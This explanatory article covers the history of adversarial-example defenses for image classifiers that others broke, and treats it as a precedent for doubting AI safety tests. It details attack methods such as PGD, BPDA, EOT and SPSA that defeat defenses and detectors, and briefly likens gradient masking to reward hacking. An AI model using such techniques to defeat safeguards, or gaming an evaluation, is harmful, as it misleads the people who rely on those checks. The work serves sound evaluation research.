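# Broken defenses against adversarial examples as a precedent for distrusting whole kinds of AI safety evidence

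## What is an adversarial example, and what must a defense show?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-studied cases, a program labels a photograph correctly, then mislabels it after someone alters it by an amount too small for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since proposed a great many defenses, which are changes to a model or the system around it that are supposed to make it resist such inputs. From 2017 on, other researchers repeatedly showed that published defenses did not do what their designers claimed. This matters for AI safety more widely because developers there also rely on tests to argue that a system will hold up against people who want it to fail.

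### One photograph, slightly altered

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), and later papers such as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) reproduce it. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted each of the numbers that make up the picture up or down by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a human, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (the confidence figures appear in a caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists).

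Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change can matter with a simple model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. Each shift is tiny, but they all push the total the same way, and n is large. Even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values.

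Random noise of the same size does much less harm, because its nudges mostly cancel out. Training on it also gives little protection against an attack. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained networks on noisy pictures of handwritten digits. The networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network with no special training. Training on adversarial examples reduced the rate to 17.9%. Inputs chosen by an attacker differ in kind from inputs with small random errors. Real neural networks are not linear, so the explanation from linearity is a hypothesis about them, but the result about noise doesn't depend on it.

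### The bound and the worst case

A claim about "slightly" changed images can't be tested until "slightly" has a number. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten categories, the usual number is ε = 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses this limit. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit applies to each value separately (an ℓ∞ bound), so the attacker may change every value by the full amount at once.

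The limit is meant to keep the right answer the same. At 8/255, a picture of a cat is still clearly a cat. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), most CIFAR-10 pictures become unrecognizable at 0.2, and at 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier could do better than guessing.

With the bound in place, the quantity of interest is the model's average loss in the worst case:

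$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right]$$

Here x is a picture, y is its true label, f is the model, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. 𝒟 measures the distance between the original picture and an altered version x′. For each picture, the expression finds the highest loss among all altered versions within distance ε, then averages these losses over pictures. An ordinary accuracy test has no "max". It measures how the model does on unaltered pictures, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate that. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that the inner maximization is the problem of attacking the model, and that choosing the model's weights to minimize the whole expression is the problem of defending it.

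This is a narrow idealization, as the people who use it admit. Someone disguising malware, for example, has no reason to keep the change small as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues defend the idealization by arguing that a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. That reasoning supports distrusting a model that fails, but it doesn't show that a model that withstands tiny changes will also withstand realistic attackers.

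### How an attack searches

No one can try every altered picture within the bound, so an attack has to search. The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD. When engineers train a network, they hold the pictures fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss. PGD does the reverse: it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. The guide is the gradient, which gives, for every value in the picture, the direction in which a small change would make the model's answer worse. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a search that starts from a random point within the bound and then repeats one step, which for an ℓ∞ bound is:

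$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\Big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient is ∇L, and its sign gives only the direction, up or down, in which to change each value. The step size is α. Proj then moves the result back inside B, the set of pictures within ε of the original. If one colour value is 100 in the original, ε is 8 and α is 2, the value can range from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start is 103 and the gradient keeps pointing up. The value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which Proj clips to 108, where it stays unless the gradient changes direction. PGD changes every other value in the picture at the same time. The attack that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon took a single step of size ε, while PGD may take hundreds or thousands of smaller steps.

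To test how well PGD searches, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that PGD could miss rare, more damaging points. The conjecture also requires informative gradients. A defense can make its gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this effect obfuscated gradients when it results from the defense's design.

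### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

A claim that a model is "robust" means little without a threat model, which describes the goals, capabilities and knowledge of the attacker the defense is supposed to resist. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For a malware filter, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless. The attacker's capabilities are usually limited by a bound like the one above.

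Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. When a defense has a threat model, breaking it means showing that its robustness claim is false within that model. If the claim covers changes up to a certain total size, an attack that exceeds that size while respecting some other limit may be useful to know about, but it does not refute the claim. This rule protects defenders and helps make the later record of breaks convincing.

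The usual assumption is that the attacker has white-box access, meaning they know the model, its weights and the defense. Real attackers often cannot see inside the system, but a defense that is robust to an attacker who knows everything is also robust to attackers who know less, while the reverse does not hold. The assumption follows a principle named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, which says to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. Designs leak, and a defense that depends on secrecy stops protecting against anyone who learns how it works.

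Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defense to have secrets if they work like keys. Carlini and his co-authors ask that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to work out by querying the system. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for each picture can meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output would fail the second, because an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. They also accept that the test should depend on the defense's purpose. Someone protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders may reasonably assume that attackers know less than someone measuring how badly a self-driving car's vision could fail would assume.

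### Why one attack is enough

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way to bypass a defense, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A claim of robustness covers every allowed input, so one counterexample on a given picture disproves the claim for that picture. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the picture may be safe, the attack may have been weak, or the person running it may have made a mistake.

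Running more ordinary tests cannot close this gap. Carlini and his co-authors give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system would almost certainly look like one that never fails. An attacker, however, can search for the failure deliberately.

The same asymmetry affects the field's main measurement, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The true value counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change, and nobody can compute it for networks of realistic size. Researchers instead report the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under the attacks they tried. One successful attack proves that the model fails on an input, but an input that survives them all might still fall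 to a better attack. The reported number is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and better attacks can only lower it. Certified methods, which prove that no allowed change alters the model's answer, give a lower bound, though Croce and colleagues note that it is often far below the true value.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 bound. The most robust classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its accuracy against all possible attacks within that bound is therefore at most 75.28%.

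How far a measured number sits above the truth depends partly on how researchers combine their attacks. Suppose a model classifies all of 100 pictures correctly, and two researchers attack it. Attack A defeats pictures 1 to 40, and attack B defeats pictures 41 to 80. Each researcher, working alone, reports a robust accuracy of 60%. A table with the two results side by side would suggest that the model holds up on 60% of pictures whichever attack it faces. But a real attacker may use either attack on any picture, and only pictures 81 to 100 survive both. The robust accuracy against the pair is 20%, and a third attack could lower it again. (Had both attacks defeated the same 40 pictures, the answer would have stayed at 60%, and the two separate averages cannot distinguish these cases.)

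Carlini and his co-authors therefore ask researchers to take the worst result for each picture first and to average afterwards:

$$\underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \min_{a}\ f(a(x))$$

In this formula, f(a(x)) is 1 if the model is still right about picture x after attack a, and 0 if it is wrong. They add that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined figure, so the example above is extreme. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built the per-picture rule into AutoAttack. Its four attacks run in sequence, each only on the pictures the model still gets right after the earlier attacks. The reported robust accuracy is the share of all pictures the model still gets right at the end.

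### Attacks made for the defense

AutoAttack is strong, but it is a static test, meaning that it runs a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defense. An adaptive attack is one "specifically designed to target a given defense", as Tramèr and colleagues put it. It is designed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of it, and is limited only by the threat model. Existing attacks were tuned against the models and defenses of their time, so a new defense may stop them without removing adversarial examples. Someone designing an adaptive attack works out why the usual attacks fail and builds one that avoids the obstacle. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks on its entries and publishes the lower accuracy whenever one beats AutoAttack.

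An adaptive evaluation therefore applies only to the exact version of the defense that was tested. Suppose a defended model keeps 50% robust accuracy under an adaptive attack, and its designers respond by adding a filter that smooths each picture before the model sees it. They run the saved adversarial examples through the new system, and it now gets 80% of them right. The improvement might be real, but the attacker computed those pictures against a model without the filter, and an attacker who knew about the filter would compute different ones. The saved pictures are only a static test of the new system, and a weak one, because the designers added the filter to defeat them. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn against testing a defense with the same attack used to train it, because the defense has already adjusted to that attack. Any change to a model's architecture or training can make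 a previously successful attack less effective, so the 80% figure is not evidence of robustness until someone has attacked the filtered system with the filter in mind.

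## How can a defense stop the standard attacks and still be weak?

When PGD finds no adversarial example, the model may have none within the bound, or the gradient may have failed to lead the search to one. Robust accuracy is equally high in both cases. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for models that lack useful gradients but still have adversarial examples. It illustrates this with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a picture the label of the most similar picture in its training set. The label is constant within a region and changes abruptly at the edge, so an attack has no slope to follow even when the edge is close. In the paper's workaround, the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and submits the resulting pictures to the defended model. One defended model, which the researchers approximated with Google's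 Prediction API, misclassified up to 71.25% of these pictures.

Masking a model's gradients is easy. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a staircase function that rounds each input value to one of 255 levels. Adding it to an undefended model only reduces the model's precision to that of an 8-bit image file. But the staircase is flat between its steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER, a score that uses sampled gradients to estimate how large a change a model can withstand, would sample only zeros and rate a fragile model as highly robust. Because CLEVER doesn't run attacks, the example shows that masking can distort any evaluation that relies on gradients, not only PGD, the most common one.

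Some networks learn to mask their gradients during training, for example when engineers train them against only a one-step attack. Obfuscated gradients, by contrast, come from the defense's design, whether or not the designers intended them. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes: operations with no useful slope (shattered gradients), randomness (stochastic gradients), and very long computations (vanishing or exploding gradients).

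### Rounding, and a stand-in for the gradient

Rounding is the simplest source of shattered gradients. Take a toy classifier with two input values, a and b, and a single score:

$$s = 2g(a) - 3g(b) + 0.6$$

The classifier answers "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The only defense is the function g, which rounds to the nearest 0.1 in the hope of removing small adversarial changes. At the point (0.52, 0.48), both values round to 0.5, so s = 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 and the answer is "cat". A tiny change to a or b doesn't change either rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and PGD does not move. Starting from a random point nearby doesn't help, because the gradient is almost certainly zero there too.

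An attacker who knows about g can use it when computing the score but treat it as returning its input unchanged when computing the gradient. The gradient is then (2, −3), so lowering a and raising b will lower the score. A step of 0.08 in each value leads to (0.44, 0.56), which rounds to (0.4, 0.6). The score becomes s = 0.8 − 1.8 + 0.6 = −0.4, and the answer changes to "dog". Without rounding, the same step would have taken the score from 0.2 to −0.2. The rounding hid the direction of the step but did not protect this point against it.

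Suppose the attacker moves in steps of 0.02 instead. The score stays at 0.1 for three steps and drops to −0.4 on the fourth. An attack that stopped whenever a step left the score unchanged would stop after the first step, but the substitute gradient keeps pointing in the same direction.

Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. A network computes its answer in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass, and BPDA replaces the troublesome operation in the backward pass only. For a classifier f behind a preprocessing step g that changes pictures only slightly, the approximation at a picture x̂ is:

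$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the picture through g, takes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies it to the original picture. This works because g(x) is close to x, so the attacker can leave g out of the gradient. Designers need g(x) to stay close to x because altering pictures heavily would hurt accuracy on ones that haven't been attacked. If g does not resemble the identity, the attacker computes the gradient with a smooth function that approximates g. Either approximation makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The attacker must still use g itself on the forward pass. When Athalye and his co-authors used the approximation on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times weaker against another.

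Thermometer encoding is an instructive case of shattered gradients. In *Thermometer Encoding* (2018), Buckman, Roy and colleagues replaced each colour value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like the rising column of a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had blamed for adversarial examples. Ordinary gradient descent cannot run on such an input, so they wrote their own iterative attack for it and trained the network on that attack's output. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00%, the best earlier result, to 79.16%.

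Athalye and colleagues reproduced the figure of about 80% with the designers' attack. Then, on the backward pass, they replaced each zero-or-one threshold with a ramp that stays at 0 up to the threshold and rises steadily after it. Accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50% at the same bound, so the encoding had made the model worse. With the encoding but no adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 0%. They attribute the 30% to training only against the designers' comparatively weak attack, which left the network unable to adapt to a stronger one. The designers had also tested with that attack, so they could not see its weakness.

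Ignorance of the problem does not explain the mistake, because one of the four designers of thermometer encoding, Ian Goodfellow, also co-wrote the 2016 paper that named gradient masking and the note about the staircase.

### Averaging over the randomness

A designer can also make the model behave a little differently each time it runs. Suppose half of the model's random settings give a gradient of +3 for one pixel and the other half give −1. An attacker who draws one setting gets the wrong direction half the time, so the search moves back and forth. The average gradient over all settings is +1, so the attacker should increase the pixel's value.

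This is the idea of Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. The attacker stops trying to fool the model under one random transformation t and raises the expected loss over all of them. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a sample of k transformations gives a usable estimate:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x)), y\big)$$

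At each step, the attacker draws k new transformations, averages their gradients and uses the average to adjust the picture. The attacker can do this because the white-box assumption includes knowing how the model draws its transformations. The attacker doesn't need to predict which transformation the model will draw when it classifies the picture.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a defense of this kind for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The system resizes each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then places it at random in a 331-pixel frame and fills the rest with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns and needs no retraining. A version of the system came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition for defenses, scoring 0.924 against 156 attacks. Without the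 randomization, the adversarially trained model it was built on scored 0.773 and came 56th.

The designers considered attackers who knew about the randomization. They wrote that the strongest attack would account for all 12,528 patterns, but called this "computationally impossible" because it would take extremely long and might never converge. They tested an attack on 21 patterns instead. Under an iterative attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change, their defended Inception-v3 classifier was 96.9% accurate when the attacker ignored the randomization, 97.4% when the attacker assumed one fixed pattern, and 62.9% when the attacker worked against the 21. A one-step attack on the 21 patterns that was allowed larger changes reduced accuracy to 32.8%, the lowest they reported for that network.

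Attacking 21 patterns instead of one had already lowered the defense's accuracy by more than thirty points, which was a reason to expect that attacking more patterns would lower it further. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack on 21 patterns overfits to those 21. With EOT, which draws new random patterns at each step, they reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% within a bound of 0.031. They also used a stricter test than the original, counting an attack as successful only when the model got the same picture wrong ten times out of ten. Xie and colleagues were probably right that nobody could optimize against all 12,528 patterns at every step, but they wrongly assumed that an attacker has to. A small random sample at each step gives a good enough estimate of the average.

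### Very long computations

Some defenses clean each picture with a long iterative procedure before classifying it. An attacker can in principle calculate a gradient through every iteration, but that gradient is a product of many factors, one for each iteration, so it can become too small or too large to guide the attack. Over 200 iterations, a factor of 0.9 each time would shrink it to less than a billionth of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 would enlarge it about 190 million times.

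PixelDefend uses a generative model, which learns what typical training pictures look like, to shift each picture toward a more typical one nearby. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an otherwise undefended classifier. It dismissed attacks that differentiate through the whole system as impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues avoided calculating that gradient by using BPDA, which applies because the cleaned picture is close to the original. Their attack cut accuracy to 9%.

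Reparameterization, or a change of variable, is the technique meant specifically for long computations. Let g be the cleaning procedure. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then searches over z instead of over pictures x, and submits x = h(z). The cleaning has no effect on this input, and the gradient has to pass through h only once.

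Defense-GAN, which its designers tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, offers a natural choice of h. It trains a generator G that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an input, it looks for the generated picture closest to that input and classifies the generated picture instead. The attacker can therefore search directly among generated pictures, by minimizing:

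$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated picture close to the original x. The second rewards a wrong answer from the classifier, and c sets the balance between them. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples with this method every time, at an average distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier.

But this attack, a change of variable, defeats only an idealized Defense-GAN that always finds the closest generated picture. The real system uses an approximate search that often ends on a different picture, so the adversarial examples stopped working. BPDA did better against the real system but still left it with 55% accuracy. The change of variable therefore proves that the principle behind Defense-GAN is unsound, but it did not break any defense in the study as built. The remaining accuracy came from errors in the search,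 which nobody had designed as protection.

### Attacks that need no gradient

An attacker can also give up on the gradient and measure how the score responds to changes of a definite size. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, adapted an older optimization method called SPSA for this. The attacker picks a random pattern v of plus and minus ones, one for every value in the picture, and computes the score f twice, at x + δv and at x − δv. Each pattern gives one estimate of the gradient:

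$$g_i = \frac{f(x + \delta v_i) - f(x - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i^{-1}$$

Here v⁻¹ takes the reciprocal of each entry of v, which leaves v unchanged because every entry is 1 or −1. The attacker averages the estimates over many patterns, then takes a step and projects back into the bound, as PGD does. Each estimate needs only two runs of the model, however many pixels the picture has.

The toy classifier shows why finite changes, if they are large enough, succeed where the true gradient fails. At (0.52, 0.48) with δ = 0.08, v = (1, −1) gives scores of 0.6 and −0.4, so the estimate is (6.25, −6.25). With v = (1, 1), the scores are 0 and 0.2, so the estimate is (−1.25, −1.25). The average of the two estimates is (2.5, −3.75), which points in the same direction as (2, −3). With δ = 0.02, all four scores would be 0.1 and the attacker would learn nothing.

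Using SPSA, Uesato and colleagues cut the accuracy of a JPEG-compression defense on ImageNet from 15% to 0%. They also cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, from 75% under the strongest earlier attack. Athalye's team independently obtained a similar figure, 9%, with BPDA, so two quite different searches had found adversarial examples that the original tests missed. Uesato's team also attacked the randomization defense, averaging over random patterns much as EOT does, and cut its accuracy below 1% with changes of at most 2 intensity levels out of 255, a quarter of the limit Athalye's team had used.

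A model's "obscurity" to an attack is the gap between its true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack finds. Nobody can calculate this gap exactly, but a designer can still ask, before running any test, whether the evaluation would find adversarial examples if the model had them.

Gradient-free attacks are a poor default, however. They are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks, and PixelDefend was especially slow to attack because the model has to clean the picture on every run. An SPSA attack may fail only because the attacker ran out of computing time. Athalye and his co-authors argue that, in this setting, a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

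Breaking some defenses took no special technique because their gradients were usable. The winner of the 2017 competition cleaned images with a differentiable neural network. Its designers' "white-box" test reused adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier, and the defense kept 75% accuracy on that test in Uesato's replication. Ordinary PGD against the cleaner and the classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%.

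### The nine defenses of ICLR 2018

To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined every defense paper accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof. They left out two defenses with provable guarantees, because they were asking how far to trust tests, and a third that claimed security only against attackers without access to the model. They attacked each remaining one under the threat model in its own paper.

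| Defense | Data and bound | Cause of obfuscated gradients | Attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Shattered | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression and image quilting | ImageNet, 0.005 (ℓ2) | Shattered, some also stochastic | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
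| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, 0.005 (ℓ2) | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | None found | Iterative gradient attack | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | None found | Iterative gradient attack | 15% |

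The bounds marked ℓ2 limit the root-mean-square change over the whole picture, and the others limit the change to each value. The rows do not rank the defenses, because digits are much easier to defend than photographs and the bounds differ. Thermometer encoding, the input transformations and PixelDefend were also proposed in combination with adversarial training, but the table gives the accuracy of each method alone.

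Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye's team broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. The complete breaks include defenses left with 5% and 9% accuracy, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories. The other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, kept the robustness their designers had claimed because they do not rely on obfuscated gradients. The team included every eligible paper from one conference, which guards against the suspicion that it picked easy targets.

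One of the six, the intrinsic-dimensionality method, compares a picture with its nearest neighbors. The paper that introduced it described it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. The paper also reported an adaptive attack, which failed because the nearest neighbors change as the picture changes, so the gradient toward the current neighbors is a bad guide. Athalye's team did not use that gradient. They ignored the detector and made examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, and these got past the detector too.

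Another entry turned out to rest on an error. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, report that the attackers had tested a weakened copy of the defense. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network and averages the answers over many runs. Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the copy, left out the averaging. To recover normal accuracy on unaltered pictures, he then kept more of the network switched on than the designers had prescribed, which weakened the defense. The 2018 attack failed against a correct version, producing the attacker's chosen wrong label less than half the time even after 10,000 steps.

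Guneet Dhillon, one of the designers, and Carlini then noticed that examples made on the undefended network reached 70%. So they tried BPDA, leaving the random switching out of the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The table's conclusion about the defense still held, but the published evidence for it had been wrong for two years. They found the mistake only because both teams had released their code. They also warn that BPDA is not a universal remedy, because its gradient is deliberately incorrect and careless use often makes an attack weaker.

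### Five warning signs

The examples above contain clues that the original tests were too weak. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs of masked gradients, each of which should be impossible, or very unlikely, if the attack is working properly.

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse it has probably become stuck. Xie and colleagues' own results hinted at this, with 32.8% accuracy under the one-step attack and 62.9% under the iterative one, although the two attacks worked under different limits.
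2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker has all the information of a black-box attacker and more. For thermometer encoding, examples transferred from another model had left 67% accuracy, while the designers' white-box attack left 80%.
3. An attack without any limit on the change does not succeed every time. Such an attacker could swap the picture for a different one, so every classifier ought to fail. On Defense-GAN, an unlimited attack had caused errors on only 30% of pictures for the weakest model and under 5% for the strongest.
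4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Even 100,000 blind draws within the bound should not beat a search with a working guide.
5. A larger bound does not raise the success rate. Every change that a small bound allows is also available under a larger one, so success cannot properly fall, and a much larger bound should raise it considerably.

Athalye and his co-authors warn that the list may miss some cases of masking, so a defense could show none of the signs and still rely on it. Checking for the signs can also be difficult. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that black-box attacks need a lot of computing and are very sensitive to their settings. It compares masking to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure, and notes that a defense may come to depend on masking despite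 its designers' best efforts.

A defense examined in 2024 still had this problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) examined a classifier that takes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, collects predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with an unusual voting rule. The classifier kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Its designers also argued that attacks on it produced changes that looked like the target category, as they do for many robust models.

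Zhang and colleagues first plotted the loss around a picture and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother when they held the randomness fixed. They then tested the evaluation itself by retraining the model's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The designers' original attack found one only 60% of the time, which showed that the attack could fail even when an adversarial example existed.

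Their own attack on the defense used only known techniques. PGD with 500 steps left 54.0% accuracy. They then computed the adversarial examples on a copy of the model that took a plain average instead of the unusual vote, and transferred them to the real model, which left 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness lowered this to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss function lowered it to 11.3%. These figures come from 100 pictures and vary by two or three points between runs, much less than the total drop. The changes to the pictures did resemble the target category, but this was not evidence of robustness.

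The first published version of this attack was faulty. It ran in several stages and measured the allowed change in each stage from the previous stage's output, so the total change could reach ten times the bound. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the error. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial examples to disk and checked them with a separate program that only ran them through the original defense.

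## How often did published defenses fail when other researchers attacked them?

Breaking a defense shows that one claim was false. Judging how common false claims were also requires knowing how many defenses the attackers tried and how they picked them. The record begins with one defense that looked unusually strong.

### Defensive distillation

An image classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each category, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, added a constant T, the temperature, to this function:

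$$\mathrm{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. To build the defense, engineers train one network at a high temperature and use its probabilities as labels for the training pictures, so that a digit might carry the label "80% seven, 20% one". They train a second network of the same size on these labels at the same temperature, then set the temperature back to 1 when they use it. The softer labels were meant to stop the second network from overfitting. On one network, the success rate of the tested attack fell from 95% to less than 0.5%.

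They attributed the gain to distillation shrinking the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, an effect later called gradient masking. Training at T = 100 and running at T = 1 makes the logits far larger (their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482), so softmax gives one category a probability of almost exactly 1. The gradient becomes so small that it rounds to zero when stored as a 32-bit number.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified an older attack by dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T again before the softmax and making two other small changes. On handwritten digits, the older attack had made a distilled network give the attacker's chosen wrong label only 0.45% of the time. The modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time, changing 36 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network,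 although Carlini and Wagner note that they had tuned it for distilled ones.

In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the one-step attack from the panda example. This doesn't conflict with Carlini and Wagner's result, because a defense may keep stopping one attack after another has broken it. Dividing the logits by T did not make the one-step attack work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

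A few weeks later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change. All three succeeded on 100% of pictures against distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner also reran an experiment that had seemed to support the defense. Originally, raising the temperature had steadily reduced the older attack's success, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With one of the new attacks, the correlation between the temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network was −0.05, so raising the temperature had only made the old attack fail more often.

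*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposes a modified version of the defense and acknowledges that attackers can now evade the original.

### Ten detectors from seven papers

Few defenses could classify adversarial examples correctly, so some designers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined the ten methods in the first seven papers to propose detectors. Because they chose the papers by date, they had little room to pick weak targets.

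Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it was trained but not the resulting parameters. The attacker who knows everything has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. For several detectors, Carlini and Wagner combined the two into a single classifier, G, with an extra category, "adversarial". G keeps the classifier's logits for the real categories and gives the extra category the logit m(1 + d), where m is the highest real logit and d is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the input. Suppose m is 8. If d is 0.5, the extra category's logit is 12, so G labels the input adversarial. If d is −0.5, that logit is only 4, so G chooses the real category with logit 8. An ordinary attack that makes G choose a particular real category therefore evades the detector too.

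Some of the detectors use principal component analysis, which describes each picture as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much each pattern varies across the data. In the table, "larger changes" means changes larger than those needed to fool the same classifier without the detector.

| What the detector relied on | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
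| An extra "adversarial" category in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, catching 70% cost 40% false alarms | Always succeeded, with changes 10% larger |
| A separate network that judges the picture | Caught 98% on MNIST; same weakness on CIFAR-10 | Always succeeded, with changes about 10% larger |
| A separate network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Evaded it, with changes 34% larger |
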